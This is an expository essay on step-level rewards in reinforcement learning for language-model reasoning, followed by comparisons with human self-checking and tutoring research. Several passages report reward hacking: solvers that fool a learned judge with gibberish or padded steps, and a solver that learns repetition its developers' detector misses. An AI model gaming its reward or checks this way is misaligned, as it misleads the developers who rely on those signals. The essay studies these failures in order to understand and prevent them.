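Gating limits when step scores affect training. When a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, *VeriGate* trains the model on the answers alone, as in GRPO. It uses the judge's step scores only when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO provides no learning signal. For each step, Agrawal and colleagues then add up the judge's scores from that step onward, subtract the average over all steps of all attempts, and divide by the standard deviation.

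They prove that this keeps the update unchanged when a distortion shifts or stretches the scores of all attempts at a question equally. For example, the solver gains nothing from a pompous style that adds 0.1 to every score. The proof doesn't cover padding a single attempt with extra steps, which still raises its sums relative to the others. The gate is the main protection, because it prevents the judge from being used on any question that the solver can sometimes answer.

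For the 1.5-billion-parameter solver, these are averages over six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answers only (Dr. GRPO, an improved version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

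The gate made a larger difference than how the scores were combined. VeriGate beat the better of the two answer-only methods by 1.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.6% with VeriGate and 42.0% with GRPO. The paper reports gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative improvements. Much of the 12% gain, which is for the 7-billion-parameter model, comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

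Agrawal and colleagues also checked for exploitation using a second judge that was not involved in training. On a set of hard questions, the solver trained on products of step scores scored 0.51 with the training judge and 0.03 with the second judge. VeriGate's solver scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both solvers answered under 2% of the questions correctly, so the training judge had given the first solver about half the maximum score for solutions that were almost all wrong.

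A stricter version of gating ignores the judge when the final answer is correct. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for one calculus problem whose answer is 117. A solution that reaches 117 gets 1.0 regardless of its steps, and one that reaches 118, a known near miss, gets 0.6. The judge scores the steps only in the remaining solutions. It also flags repetition, because solvers tended to repeat early steps that earned partial credit. A flagged solution loses 0.3 unless its answer is correct.

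### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its report on R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The report lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models weren't good enough, and people can't label at the necessary scale.
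- A learned judge inevitably leads to exploitation, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek acknowledged that process reward models, which score each reasoning step, are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. But it found that in large-scale reinforcement learning, their benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example of the last reason in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. A solver was training on mathematics with a language model as its judge when its reward suddenly jumped to nearly perfect. Its solutions started out sensibly and then turned into nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data had not included such text, and the judge happened to give it full marks. Karpathy added that developers can train the judge to reject this string,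 but that each new judge will have other weaknesses of the same kind.

Checking the final answer has weaknesses too. In one run that rewarded both steps and correct answers, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards. After 360 stable updates, some solutions that reached the right answer became extremely long and repetitive. The answer checker marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers gave such solutions no reward, the solver learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

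### Positive results in 2025 and 2026

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, addresses each of DeepSeek's objections. It uses implicit rewards, which score every token, so nobody has to define a step. The only labels it needs come from checking the final answer. Because the solver's new solutions are already checked this way, the reward model can keep training on them, which makes it harder for the solver to drift into text unlike what the reward model was trained on. The update adds the token scores to the ordinary reward for the answer.

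After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same training with the answer reward alone. PRIME had nearly matched that lower score after 80 updates, with 36.8%, but fell slightly to 36.5% after 160. By update 592 it had reached 43.9%.

Implicit rewards are poor at locating errors, scoring 41.5 on ProcessBench, so it is doubtful that PRIME works by crediting the right steps. Better judging does seem to help, however. In an experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter solver, Gao, Chen and colleagues raised the judge's ProcessBench score from 25.4 to 39.1 by training it on partial solutions. The solver reached 16.3% with this judge and 14.0% with an older kind of implicit judge, which had scored 27.8 on ProcessBench.

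Cheng and colleagues found that process rewards alone, combined by taking the minimum, were about as good as checking answers, and that using both was best:

| Average over five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answers checked | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step rewards only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step rewards, one answer in ten checked | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

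The runs with step rewards also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. The 53.3% deserves some caution because nearly all of its five-point lead over checked answers comes from AMC23, where the score was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 0.6 points. The other two solvers improved more evenly, which makes the benefit of combining the rewards more believable. These figures are for the best saved version of each model. The step rewards still relied on human labour, since the judge had trained on PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset.

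Step rewards are easier to define when the steps are actions. *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that alternates between thinking and running short programs. It splits each reference solution into separate exercises. In each exercise, the model sees the correct history up to some point, thinks, and writes the next action. The reward is the similarity between that action and the reference action, and the thinking gets no score. Because each exercise has its own immediate reward, there is no credit to divide among steps.

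After this training, a Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 48.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 43.8% after fine-tuning on example solutions. The paper highlights a rise on AIME 2024 from 3.2% to 40.4%, but fine-tuning alone had already brought the model to 38.3%. The main results don't include a run with outcome rewards on the same data, so they don't show that rewarding steps works better than rewarding only the final answer.

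Because the similarity measure counts matching characters, it can score an incorrect action above a correct one. If the reference action is "print(7*5)", the correct alternative "print(35)" scores 0.84, while the incorrect "print(7+5)" scores 0.90. Like a step target, this reward penalises valid routes that differ from the prescribed one.

### A controlled comparison in a small model

The cleanest comparison of the two kinds of reward is also the smallest. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, published in July, trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. They used GRPO with the same settings throughout and changed only the reward:

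reward = λ × (share of correct steps) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

A program compares the model's steps with the intermediate results in the reference solutions, so there is no learned judge to exploit. Solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference receive a penalty.

| λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
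| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% |

Step rewards did better by ten points. This fits the idea that partial credit helps weak models most, because a failed attempt with two correct steps out of three still gets some reward, and fewer groups of attempts end with identical rewards.

Palandye and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the pattern in the table suggests that luck affected the results. Accuracy falls by 4.5 points when λ goes from 0 to 0.1, then rises with every further increase. They attribute the dip to conflict between the two signals, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. A gap of ten points is harder to explain that way, though confirming this would require repeated runs.

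The paper's measurements contradict the claim in its abstract that step rewards also made the reasoning more valid. On 45 questions, only 22% of the solutions from the model trained on steps alone were logically sound, compared with 40% for the answer-only model and 56% before training. The steps-only model also wrote the longest solutions, with the most surplus steps, and its solutions often contained contradictions. With λ = 0.9, 60% of the solutions were sound, so a small reward for the answer may be worth having even when it slightly reduces accuracy.

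The reward in this experiment requires exact intermediate results for every problem, which GSM8K includes. For most problems, developers don't have these results and would need a learned judge. The comparison therefore shows what step rewards can do for a small model when they are accurate, and the failures described above show how much that accuracy matters.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

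Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the industry's leading models were trained mainly with rewards for checkable outcomes, and that denser rewards had not yet led to meaningful progress in these models. They based this on DeepSeek's report on R1 and Moonshot AI's report on Kimi k1.5. Both reports date from January 2025, so they are poor evidence about how laboratories train their models at the end of 2026.

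DeepSeek has since returned to judging the reasoning, at least for proofs, which have no final answer to check. Its November 2025 report on DeepSeekMath-V2 describes training one model to write proofs, with a second model's grade of their rigour as the reward. The grade applies to the whole proof, so the reward doesn't identify which steps lowered it.

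## Conscious checking of intermediate steps in people

Suppose a person working out (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 on paper writes 7 × 5 = 30, then remembers that odd multiples of 5 end in 5. The person changes the 30 to 35, gets 29 instead of 24, and may take more care with that multiplication next time. An auxiliary loss with 35 as its step target is similar in that it gives a network a signal about the same intermediate result, not just about the answer.

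A stronger version of the analogy treats the person's conscious noticing as the counterpart of the loss. This relies on two doubtful assumptions: that consciousness helps people correct the step, and that a loss does for a network what noticing does for a person.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, compares hints for networks with teaching between people. Deep networks are easier to train when someone provides hints about what their middle levels should compute. Bengio proposes that a single human brain also has difficulty learning abstract concepts on its own, and that other people's words supply the hints. When two people look at the same scene and one names something in it, the listener's brain tries to predict the word along with everything else it observes, so it needs internal features that represent the concept. Predicting the word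 is in effect an auxiliary task. Gülçehre and Bengio interpreted their Pentomino experiment with the same idea in mind. The mechanism does not depend on consciousness, and Bengio notes that very few of the brain's features ever become conscious.

In Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Karpathy describes this checking as a way of assigning credit. He says a person who has found a solution reviews which parts went well and which didn't, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers reinforces a successful attempt as a whole. He saw no equivalent of this review in the language models of the time. Because the review comes after the solution, it can't correct the attempt being reviewed. The 2026 methods in which a model rescores its own attempt, given the correct answer, resemble this review fairly closely.

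Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, compared emotions to a value function in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). A value function is a running estimate of how well an attempt is going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without playing to the end. Sutskever's evidence was a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage, then took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. But the patient could still solve small puzzles, so the case is poor evidence that emotions check the steps of a calculation. Unlike a step target, a value function also doesn't give the correct value for the step.

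*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) uses auxiliary losses to train self-monitoring modules inspired by theories of consciousness. This is the closest link between auxiliary losses and conscious checking, but none of these comparisons equates the two.

### Passing a result to the next operation

The best evidence that consciousness matters for multi-step reasoning comes from *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009). Participants added 2 to a digit, or subtracted 2 from it, and then compared the result with 5. For example, adding 2 to 4 gives 6, which is larger than 5 even though 4 is smaller.

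In one of Sackur and Dehaene's four experiments, people had to respond to digits they had not consciously seen. They could do each operation on its own, but not the two in sequence. The other experiments used response times, signals to respond and priming to examine how people carry out the sequence. The comparison seemed to start before the addition had finished, and at first it used the original digit, so someone shown a 4 would first lean towards "smaller". Sackur and Dehaene conclude that chaining is slow, effortful and dependent on conscious control.

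*How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (2011) offers a less dramatic explanation. An unseen digit may provide too little evidence to complete the first operation. The same process could then handle both seen and unseen digits, but it would never reach the second operation with unseen ones.

A calculation supports this caution. Suppose each operation has two possible outcomes, and people get each one right 55% of the time with unseen digits. The sequence comes out right if both operations are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of trials. An experimenter needs about 400 trials for a score of 55% to lie two standard errors above chance, but about 40,000 for 50.5%. Chaining could therefore appear to fail even if consciousness contributed nothing of its own.

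The experiment also varied whether people saw the digit, not whether they were conscious of the intermediate 6, and nobody had to find or correct a mistake. It therefore shows at most that people must consciously see the input to chain operations.

Chaining mental steps slows people down even when everything is visible. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people do two quick tasks in a row. In one condition the second task used the result of the first, and in the other the tasks were independent. Responses were slower and more variable when the tasks were chained, beyond the usual effect of doing one task after another.

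One account of this effect uses the global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) describes a model of such a workspace built from simulated neurons. Information outside the workspace has only brief, local effects, while information inside it can persist and be sent to whichever processor carries out the next operation. The model performs three tasks, each requiring a different chain of operations. It explains why chaining needs a memory and a way of routing results, but these could do the job without any conscious experience.

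Some psychologists reject the limit. Sklar and colleagues (2012) argued that people can do effortful arithmetic without awareness, using a technique that keeps an image shown to one eye out of awareness by flashing patterns at the other. Other researchers have since disputed the result. Hassin went further with the "Yes It Can" principle, which holds that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious ones can. *Definitely maybe* (2015) examines this principle.

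### Errors that people correct without noticing

People may be able to detect an error without being conscious of it. About a tenth of a second after a wrong response, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative wave called the error negativity. A positive wave follows, apparently only when people notice the error. For about a decade, studies reported similar error negativities for noticed and unnoticed errors, which suggested that the brain detects errors unconsciously. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, reviewed this evidence and concluded that researchers can no longer assume the error negativity is unrelated to awareness.

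In experiments that hide the stimulus behind a mask, the error negativity appears only on trials where people see the stimulus, however strong the mask is. But when they don't see it, they can still judge better than chance whether their response was wrong. There may be two mechanisms, an all-or-none evaluation of responses to visible stimuli and a weaker statistical sense of confidence for the rest. In lecture slides at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) includes error detection and number processing among the things the brain can do unconsciously.

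The evidence on correction is clearer, though it concerns movements. In *Becoming aware of subliminal responses*, Ficarella, Rochet and Burle recorded the electrical activity of the muscles that people used to respond. Sometimes the muscle for the wrong response became active, but too weakly to produce that response, and the person then gave the right one. People were poor at noticing these partial errors, but they corrected all of them. The perfect correction rate is partly a matter of definition, since an uncorrected partial error would count as an ordinary error. *Detecting and correcting partial errors* (2013) reports that partial errors produce the early negative wave but not the later positive one.

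So people can correct a response before it is complete without being aware of the error. But stopping a finger is much simpler than finding a faulty multiplication. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (2022) addresses this objection with evidence from typing, where correcting an error takes more than redirecting one movement. Still, a skilled typist has practised the right sequence thousands of times, unlike someone solving a new problem.

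### Rosenthal's objection

The philosopher Rosenthal (2008) argues in *Consciousness and its function* that consciousness adds little or nothing to reasoning. On his theory, a thought is conscious when the person has a further thought about having it, called a higher-order thought. He distinguishes the effects of a thought from any benefit of being aware of it. For example, the thought that 7 × 5 = 30 leads to the answer 24 because of its content, whether or not the person is aware of having it.

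Rolls proposed that higher-order thoughts help a person find the faulty step in a long chain of reasoning, because finding it requires thinking about each step and how the steps connect. Rosenthal replies that a faulty step will probably clash with other beliefs, and that the clash locates the error. In the sum, 30 clashes with the belief that odd multiples of 5 end in 5. The two beliefs can interact, and the better supported one can prevail, without the person thinking about their own thinking.

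This reply explains how people detect an error better than how they locate it. A clash between beliefs means that at least one is false, but it doesn't identify which. Some faulty steps also don't clash with any nearby belief. For example, 7 × 5 = 45 satisfies the rule about the last digit. A higher-order thought doesn't solve these problems either, because being aware of having thought "45" doesn't make it look wrong. Going back over the multiplication does help, so the dispute is about whether people can do that unconsciously.

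Rosenthal accepts that people apply explicit rules, such as those of arithmetic, more efficiently when they reason consciously. He proposes that this is because people learn such rules in words, and putting a step into words makes the reasoning both more efficient and conscious. If this is right, the efficiency comes from the wording and consciousness is a by-product, so the human counterpart of a written chain of thought is speech.

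The experimental support for Rosenthal's view is weaker than his argument for it. He relies partly on findings by Dijksterhuis and colleagues that people make better complex consumer choices when they deliberate unconsciously, and others have since disputed those findings. Choosing what to buy also differs from doing a sum, because no step has to use the exact result of the one before. But Sackur and Dehaene's later experiment doesn't refute Rosenthal, because it concerns whether people consciously perceive a digit, and he explicitly leaves aside the function of conscious perception.

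### The checker as something the brain learns

In *Learning to Be Conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues (2020) propose that the brain becomes conscious by unconsciously learning to describe its own activity to itself. In the simplest version, one network learns about the world and makes decisions. A second network receives the first network's internal states as input and learns to judge them, for example by estimating how likely a decision is to be right.

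The second network in this theory resembles a readout attached to a hidden state, which brings the human case closer to machine learning. But when a readout turns a hidden state into "35", its output describes the sum, whereas the second network's output describes the first network, such as that it has a representation of 35 and how far to trust it.

Cleeremans and colleagues also predict when people will check. Weak representations influence behaviour too little to need control, and very strong ones, such as those behind a practised skill, are usually reliable without it. Conscious control is most useful for representations of intermediate strength. A child learning multiplication would therefore check 7 × 5, while an accountant would not. The accountant can start checking again at any time, whereas developers drop an auxiliary loss whether or not the model's skill is reliable.

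### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A language model that corrects itself in its chain of thought is a closer counterpart to conscious checking than a step loss is. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel gives the example of a model that writes "Oh wait" and backs up.

| | Person checking a sum | Auxiliary loss with step targets | Model correcting its written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
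| Source of the correct value | The person works it out again | The training data | The model works it out again |
| When the check acts | During the reasoning | Only in training | During the reasoning |
| Effect on the current answer | Can correct it | None | Can correct it |
| Separate checker | Disputed | Yes, the target comes from outside | Usually the same network |

The most important difference is that the loss can't be calculated without the correct value, which here is 35. A person can use the rule about odd multiples of 5 to reject 30 before knowing the right result. Bengio's comparison with teaching therefore fits the loss better than a comparison with self-checking, because a teacher can supply the result.

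Bengio distinguishes inference, in which a state of mind changes within seconds or less, from learning, in which connections between neurons change over minutes to days. Noticing that the 30 is wrong is part of inference, though a person may also learn from it. A step loss affects only learning. An update might raise the probability the network gives 35 from 0.2 to 0.21, but it doesn't change the answer the network has just produced. After training, a network with no other way of checking its steps will continue from a wrong 30 as readily as from a correct 35.

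The loss has an advantage over a person's own checking because a reliable step target doesn't share the network's mistakes. Suppose a person gets 10% of steps wrong and tries each wrong step again. If the second attempt fails 10% of the time, 1% of steps stay wrong. If the person tends to repeat the same mistake and the second attempt fails half the time, 5% stay wrong. Cleeremans and colleagues leave open how independent a monitor in the brain must be. They cite a classification by Fleming and Daw, in which confidence can come from the same signals as the action, from separate signals, or from signals that the action also influences.

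### Networks that predict their own states

A few researchers have given networks self-monitoring as an auxiliary task. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify pictures or film reviews and also to predict some of their own hidden activations:

loss = w_c × (classification loss) + (w_s / n) × ‖â − a‖²

Here, a is the list of n real activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and the two w's are weights. Training can lower the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict, because the activations and the prediction both depend on the network's parameters.

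In all three tasks, the networks became simpler by both of the researchers' measures. The last layer's parameters were more tightly clustered, and an estimate of the effective number of parameters generally fell. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, but it rose slightly on film reviews. On handwritten digits, networks of the two smallest sizes failed to learn the main task properly when the self-prediction weight was 20 or 50.

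A network that models itself by predicting its own activations isn't checking them for errors. It can compute 30 instead of 35, predict its activations perfectly, and get no penalty from the extra loss term. The benefit is closer to the regularisation that Szegedy and colleagues found with auxiliary classifiers.

Xie tested whether self-monitoring improves the decisions of a small agent that looks for food and avoids predators in a simulated world. One module produces a confidence estimate and a surprise signal, another predicts the agent's own hidden states five steps ahead, and a third adjusts how much the agent values later rewards. In an add-on version, the agent receives the modules' outputs as extra inputs that it can ignore. In a built-in version, low confidence increases exploration, surprise triggers communication between parts of the network, and the predicted states go directly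 into the part that chooses actions.

These are averages over 20 runs in a changing environment with noisy observations and some poisonous food:

| Agent | Food items eaten per death |
|---|---|
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| Modules added on | 0.90 |
| Modules added on, trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| Modules built into decisions | 1.08 |
| Wider network without modules | 1.18 |

The add-on modules brought no significant benefit in any environment Xie tried. The built-in version did better than the add-on version, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Its lead over the agent with no self-monitoring could easily be chance (p = 0.67). The wider network had about as many parameters as the agents with modules, so the modules' parameters may be more useful elsewhere.

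Xie found that the agent with add-on modules did not use them. In one run, its confidence estimate stayed at about 0.47, and artificially changing the estimate had almost no effect on the agent's choices. Xie concludes that self-monitoring is useful only if it is part of the decision pathway.

The design allows another explanation for the result, because the confidence estimate had no training target of its own. The auxiliary losses trained the agent to predict its hidden states, not to judge whether its choices were good, so the experiment didn't test a monitor trained to recognise mistakes.

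An auxiliary output also doesn't always have to feed into decisions. Caruana's driving network never used its prediction of the road's edge to steer, but learning to predict the edge still helped because steering and finding the edge need similar features. A step target can help in the same way, since a network that multiplies correctly needs the 35 to reach 29. By contrast, predicting its own next hidden state gives Xie's agent no comparable information about where the food is.

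## Step-by-step feedback in human learning

Researchers have not settled whether people need consciousness to check a step, but they can measure whether people learn better when someone else corrects each step. Correction by someone else is also closer to what an auxiliary loss does than self-checking is.

### Answers, steps and human tutors

Much of the evidence comes from computer tutors. The simplest kind marks only the final answer. A student who works out (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 on paper and enters 24 learns that the answer is wrong, then has to search three operations for the mistake. A step-based tutor has the student enter each operation, so it can mark 7 × 5 = 30 as the error. It compares each entry with a list of correct steps and common mistakes that experts prepared in advance.

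VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, tabulates the results of a review from the year before. The effects are in standard deviations of the test scores, and each row compares one kind of tutoring with no tutoring:

| Tutoring | Comparisons | Average effect | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Feedback on steps | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
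| Discussion of the reasoning behind steps | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human tutor | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, and an effect of 0.76 moves that student to the 78th. This gap is weaker evidence for correcting steps than it appears, because the rows come from different experiments with different students, and subtracting one row from another can give the wrong sign. For example, subtraction makes discussing the reasoning behind steps look 0.36 worse than feedback on steps alone. In the 11 experiments that compared the two directly, it was 0.16 better, though none of those differences was reliable.

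Only two experiments in the review compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. Their average effect was 0.40, and one of the two effects was reliable. Another six compared discussion of the reasoning with feedback on answers, with an average effect of 0.32. Feedback on steps or reasoning therefore probably does help more than feedback on answers, but the evidence comes from only eight experiments, and the advantage is closer to a third of a standard deviation than to the 0.45 one might infer from the table.

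Human tutors did only slightly better than step-based programs, by 0.21 standard deviations in ten direct comparisons. VanLehn uses the term "interaction plateau" for the finding that feedback on steps helps more than feedback on answers, but finer feedback adds little. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* describes an experiment in which four interactive forms of instruction worked equally well, each about one standard deviation better than reading alone.

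This contradicts a common belief that human tutors raise scores by two standard deviations. The belief goes back to a 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom. In the studies behind it, the tutored pupils also had to master each unit before starting the next. Tutoring and mastery together had an effect of 1.91, and mastery alone had an effect of 1.06. If the effects of tutoring and mastery add up, tutoring accounts for 0.85, close to the figure in the table.

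Step-based tutors, like step targets, work only when somebody knows the steps beforehand. In VanLehn's example, a program can check an essay on why the sky is blue for the expected physics, but it could help only with the mechanics of writing in an essay on why the blues are popular, because nobody can anticipate the argument.

### Immediate and delayed correction

A separate question is when to correct a step. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, describe an experiment with a program that teaches the programming language Lisp. Students did the same exercises in one of four versions, then took one test on paper and one on a computer without the tutor:

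| Feedback during practice | Exercises solved | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, and the student must fix the error at once | All | 55% |
| Error flagged at once, and the student decides when to fix it | All | 55% |
| Only when the student asks | All | 58% |
| Only whether the whole solution is correct, on request | 75% | 43% |

The first group finished fastest, and the fourth took about three times as long. The three groups with feedback on steps all had higher test scores than the fourth, but their scores did not differ reliably from each other. Step feedback therefore improved learning, but its timing affected only how quickly the groups finished.

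Anderson and colleagues attribute the low score in the last row to the unsolved exercises, and think those students might have caught up with enough time. If so, step feedback helps mainly by getting students to a correct solution they can learn from. Reinforcement learning on final answers has a similar problem with questions the model never solves.

In 90% of the exercises, the students who could ask for help wrote a complete first draft before requesting any feedback. Their feedback was therefore delayed in practice, but the delay didn't hurt their test scores.

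Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, report the same pattern with a later programming tutor. Students given immediate feedback finished the exercises fastest, and the three tutored groups performed equally well on the tests. However, another experiment with four such conditions found no difference in time or test scores. In that experiment, scores depended more on ability when students had less help. Students with less help were also more confident that they had learned the material, but they judged their mastery less accurately.

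### Faster practice, worse performance afterwards

Schooler and Anderson (1990), in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, found a case where the timing mattered a great deal. People with no experience of Lisp practised with either immediate or delayed feedback. On the second day they solved new problems and the tutor gave no feedback, though they still saw the programming language's own cryptic error messages. These are the results of the second of three experiments, which had 32 participants:

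| | Immediate feedback | Delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Practice time | 1,390 seconds | 1,699 seconds |
| Test time | 1,727 seconds | 1,156 seconds |
| Errors in the test | 45.3 | 22.0 |

Learners given immediate feedback seemed to finish practice five minutes faster, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.13). But they took more than nine minutes longer on the test and made twice as many errors, so choosing a method by practice time alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

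The first experiment had shown no such harm. Practice with immediate feedback took 40% less time, and the two groups did equally well on the second day. But the "delayed" feedback in that experiment appeared automatically as soon as the student filled in the last part of an expression, and the editor made corrections awkward. Students fixed only 7% of their errors before the tutor stepped in. In the second experiment, they had to press a key to submit their work, and they fixed 37% of their errors themselves. In the third experiment, a partial replication of both, delayed feedback had a general advantage in errors, time and self-correction.

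Schooler and Anderson offer two explanations. Reading a correction in the middle of a problem may push out of working memory the information needed to learn from the step. Delay may also give students practice at finding their own mistakes, a skill they need once the tutor is gone. The second explanation has limited direct support. In the second experiment's test, the delayed group corrected 45% of its own errors and the immediate group 30%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

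Part of the conflict with the four-version experiment may come from the researchers' use of different measures. Anderson and colleagues scored how much students got right, whereas Schooler and Anderson counted every error along the way. A student who makes twice as many mistakes but eventually fixes them scores worse only on the second measure.

The guidance hypothesis, which comes from research on movement, holds that learners come to depend on feedback. Schmidt and colleagues (1989) found that quicker feedback improved performance during practice, but delayed feedback led to better performance once feedback stopped. In experiments by Winstein and Schmidt (1990), people who received feedback on half of their practice attempts later did better without it than people who had received it on every attempt.

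This result became a textbook principle, but later evidence has weakened the case for it. McKay and colleagues (2022) pooled 61 papers on less frequent feedback in motor learning and found no significant effect, either during practice or in later tests. The results varied so much that a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Frequent feedback can evidently weaken later performance in some experiments, but it would be wrong to call this a general law of learning.

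### Naming the right step or only marking the wrong one

Schooler and Anderson also varied what the feedback contained. One version named the function the student should have used, much as a step target supplies the correct intermediate result. The other identified the function that was wrong, which is closer to a low step reward. In the first experiment, students who were told the right function made fewer detected errors during practice (22 compared with 35), but this advantage had disappeared by the second day.

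Explaining errors in the Lisp tutor similarly helped students correct them but did not improve later test scores. Anderson and colleagues report that students who got an explanation fixed their error on the first try 65% of the time, compared with 38% for students who learned only that something was wrong. The students who got explanations scored 90% on a quiz straight afterwards and 76% on the final exam, while the others scored 91% and 80%. Neither difference was significant. In a geometry tutor, explanations did produce a lasting gain, but only after the psychologist Jean McKendree rewrote them to address students' specific misunderstandings.

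The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a review of 40 studies of computerised feedback led by Fabienne van der Kleij. The least effective form was marking an answer wrong and inviting another try. Some students who received this feedback learned less than students who received none. They tended to click on other options without thinking until the computer accepted one.

Kluger and DeNisi (1996) found that over a third of the feedback interventions they reviewed lowered performance, although the average effect was positive. This makes it unsafe to assume that more feedback is better. They proposed that feedback does harm when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. Their review covers many kinds of feedback and mostly measures performance rather than learning, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of step corrections do harm.

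### Explaining steps to oneself

Learners can also work on the steps without anyone correcting them. In 1989 Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to talk through worked examples in physics. The four who later did best on problems (82% correct) gave an average of 15.3 explanations per example, and the other four (46% correct) gave 2.8. This doesn't show that explaining helps, because good students may explain more anyway.

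In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted fourteen eighth-grade pupils to explain to themselves each of 101 sentences about blood circulation. Ten others read the text twice. The researchers also asked the first group about the function of parts such as the atrium, and asked for clarification when an explanation was vague. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the first group and 22 in the second. On the hardest questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

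The second reading was meant to equalise study time, but the pupils who explained averaged 2 hours 5 minutes and those who only read averaged 1 hour 6 minutes. The readers gained more per hour of study, though a third or fourth reading would probably have added little.

Later experiments also found that self-explaining helps, but the size of the benefit depended on what the comparison group did. Across 69 comparisons with 5,917 learners, prompts to self-explain raised scores by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.67 over learners who got no extra explanation and 0.35 over learners who were given an explanation. It was 0.72 when self-explaining took longer and 0.41 when both groups took about the same time, though that difference could be due to chance. When McEldoon and colleagues (2013) gave a comparison group extra mathematics problems to fill the time, that group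 did about as well as the one that self-explained.

These comparisons exclude experiments that combined self-explanation with feedback, so the gain can't come from having one's steps corrected. It plausibly comes from connecting a step with what the learner already knows. That also fits the finding that prompts to explain the subject matter had a reliable effect, whereas prompts to explain one's own planning or performance did not. Similarly, a review of computer tutors by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, found that prompts to reflect on one's solutions had an average effect of only 0.09 over six assessments. If the gain came mainly from consciously checking one's own reasoning, these prompts should have been among the most effective.

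### Gains that depend on the test

*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems (2016)* summarises 50 controlled evaluations of computer tutors, most of which work at the level of steps. The median gain over conventional teaching was 0.66 standard deviations. Gains were much larger on tests the evaluators had written themselves than on standardised ones, which suggests that some of the learning didn't transfer far beyond the kinds of problems the tutors used. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper looked only at school mathematics, mostly comparing tutors with ordinary lessons, and found average effects between 0.01 and 0.09.

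Neither review isolates feedback on steps, because a tutoring program also changes the exercises, the pace and the role of the teacher. Gains made with a tutor can also fail to carry over to a test. Anderson and colleagues tested an algebra tutor in the 1987–88 school year, and pupils who used it did no better on paper tests than pupils who didn't. The tutor had them break each problem into boxes on a screen, while the test required line-by-line algebra, and Anderson and colleagues think the pupils couldn't see how the two corresponded. A word-problem tutor whose exercises closely resembled the test did well in the laboratory.

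### How far the parallel with networks goes

People and networks can both perform well in training and then do worse when support ends. The Lisp students who got immediate feedback, like a network with exposure bias, had little practice at working from their own mistakes. Gains can also fail to transfer, as they did with the algebra tutor and Chen's looped transformer. Losses at every pass improved the transformer's early answers but reduced its accuracy on long paths to chance.

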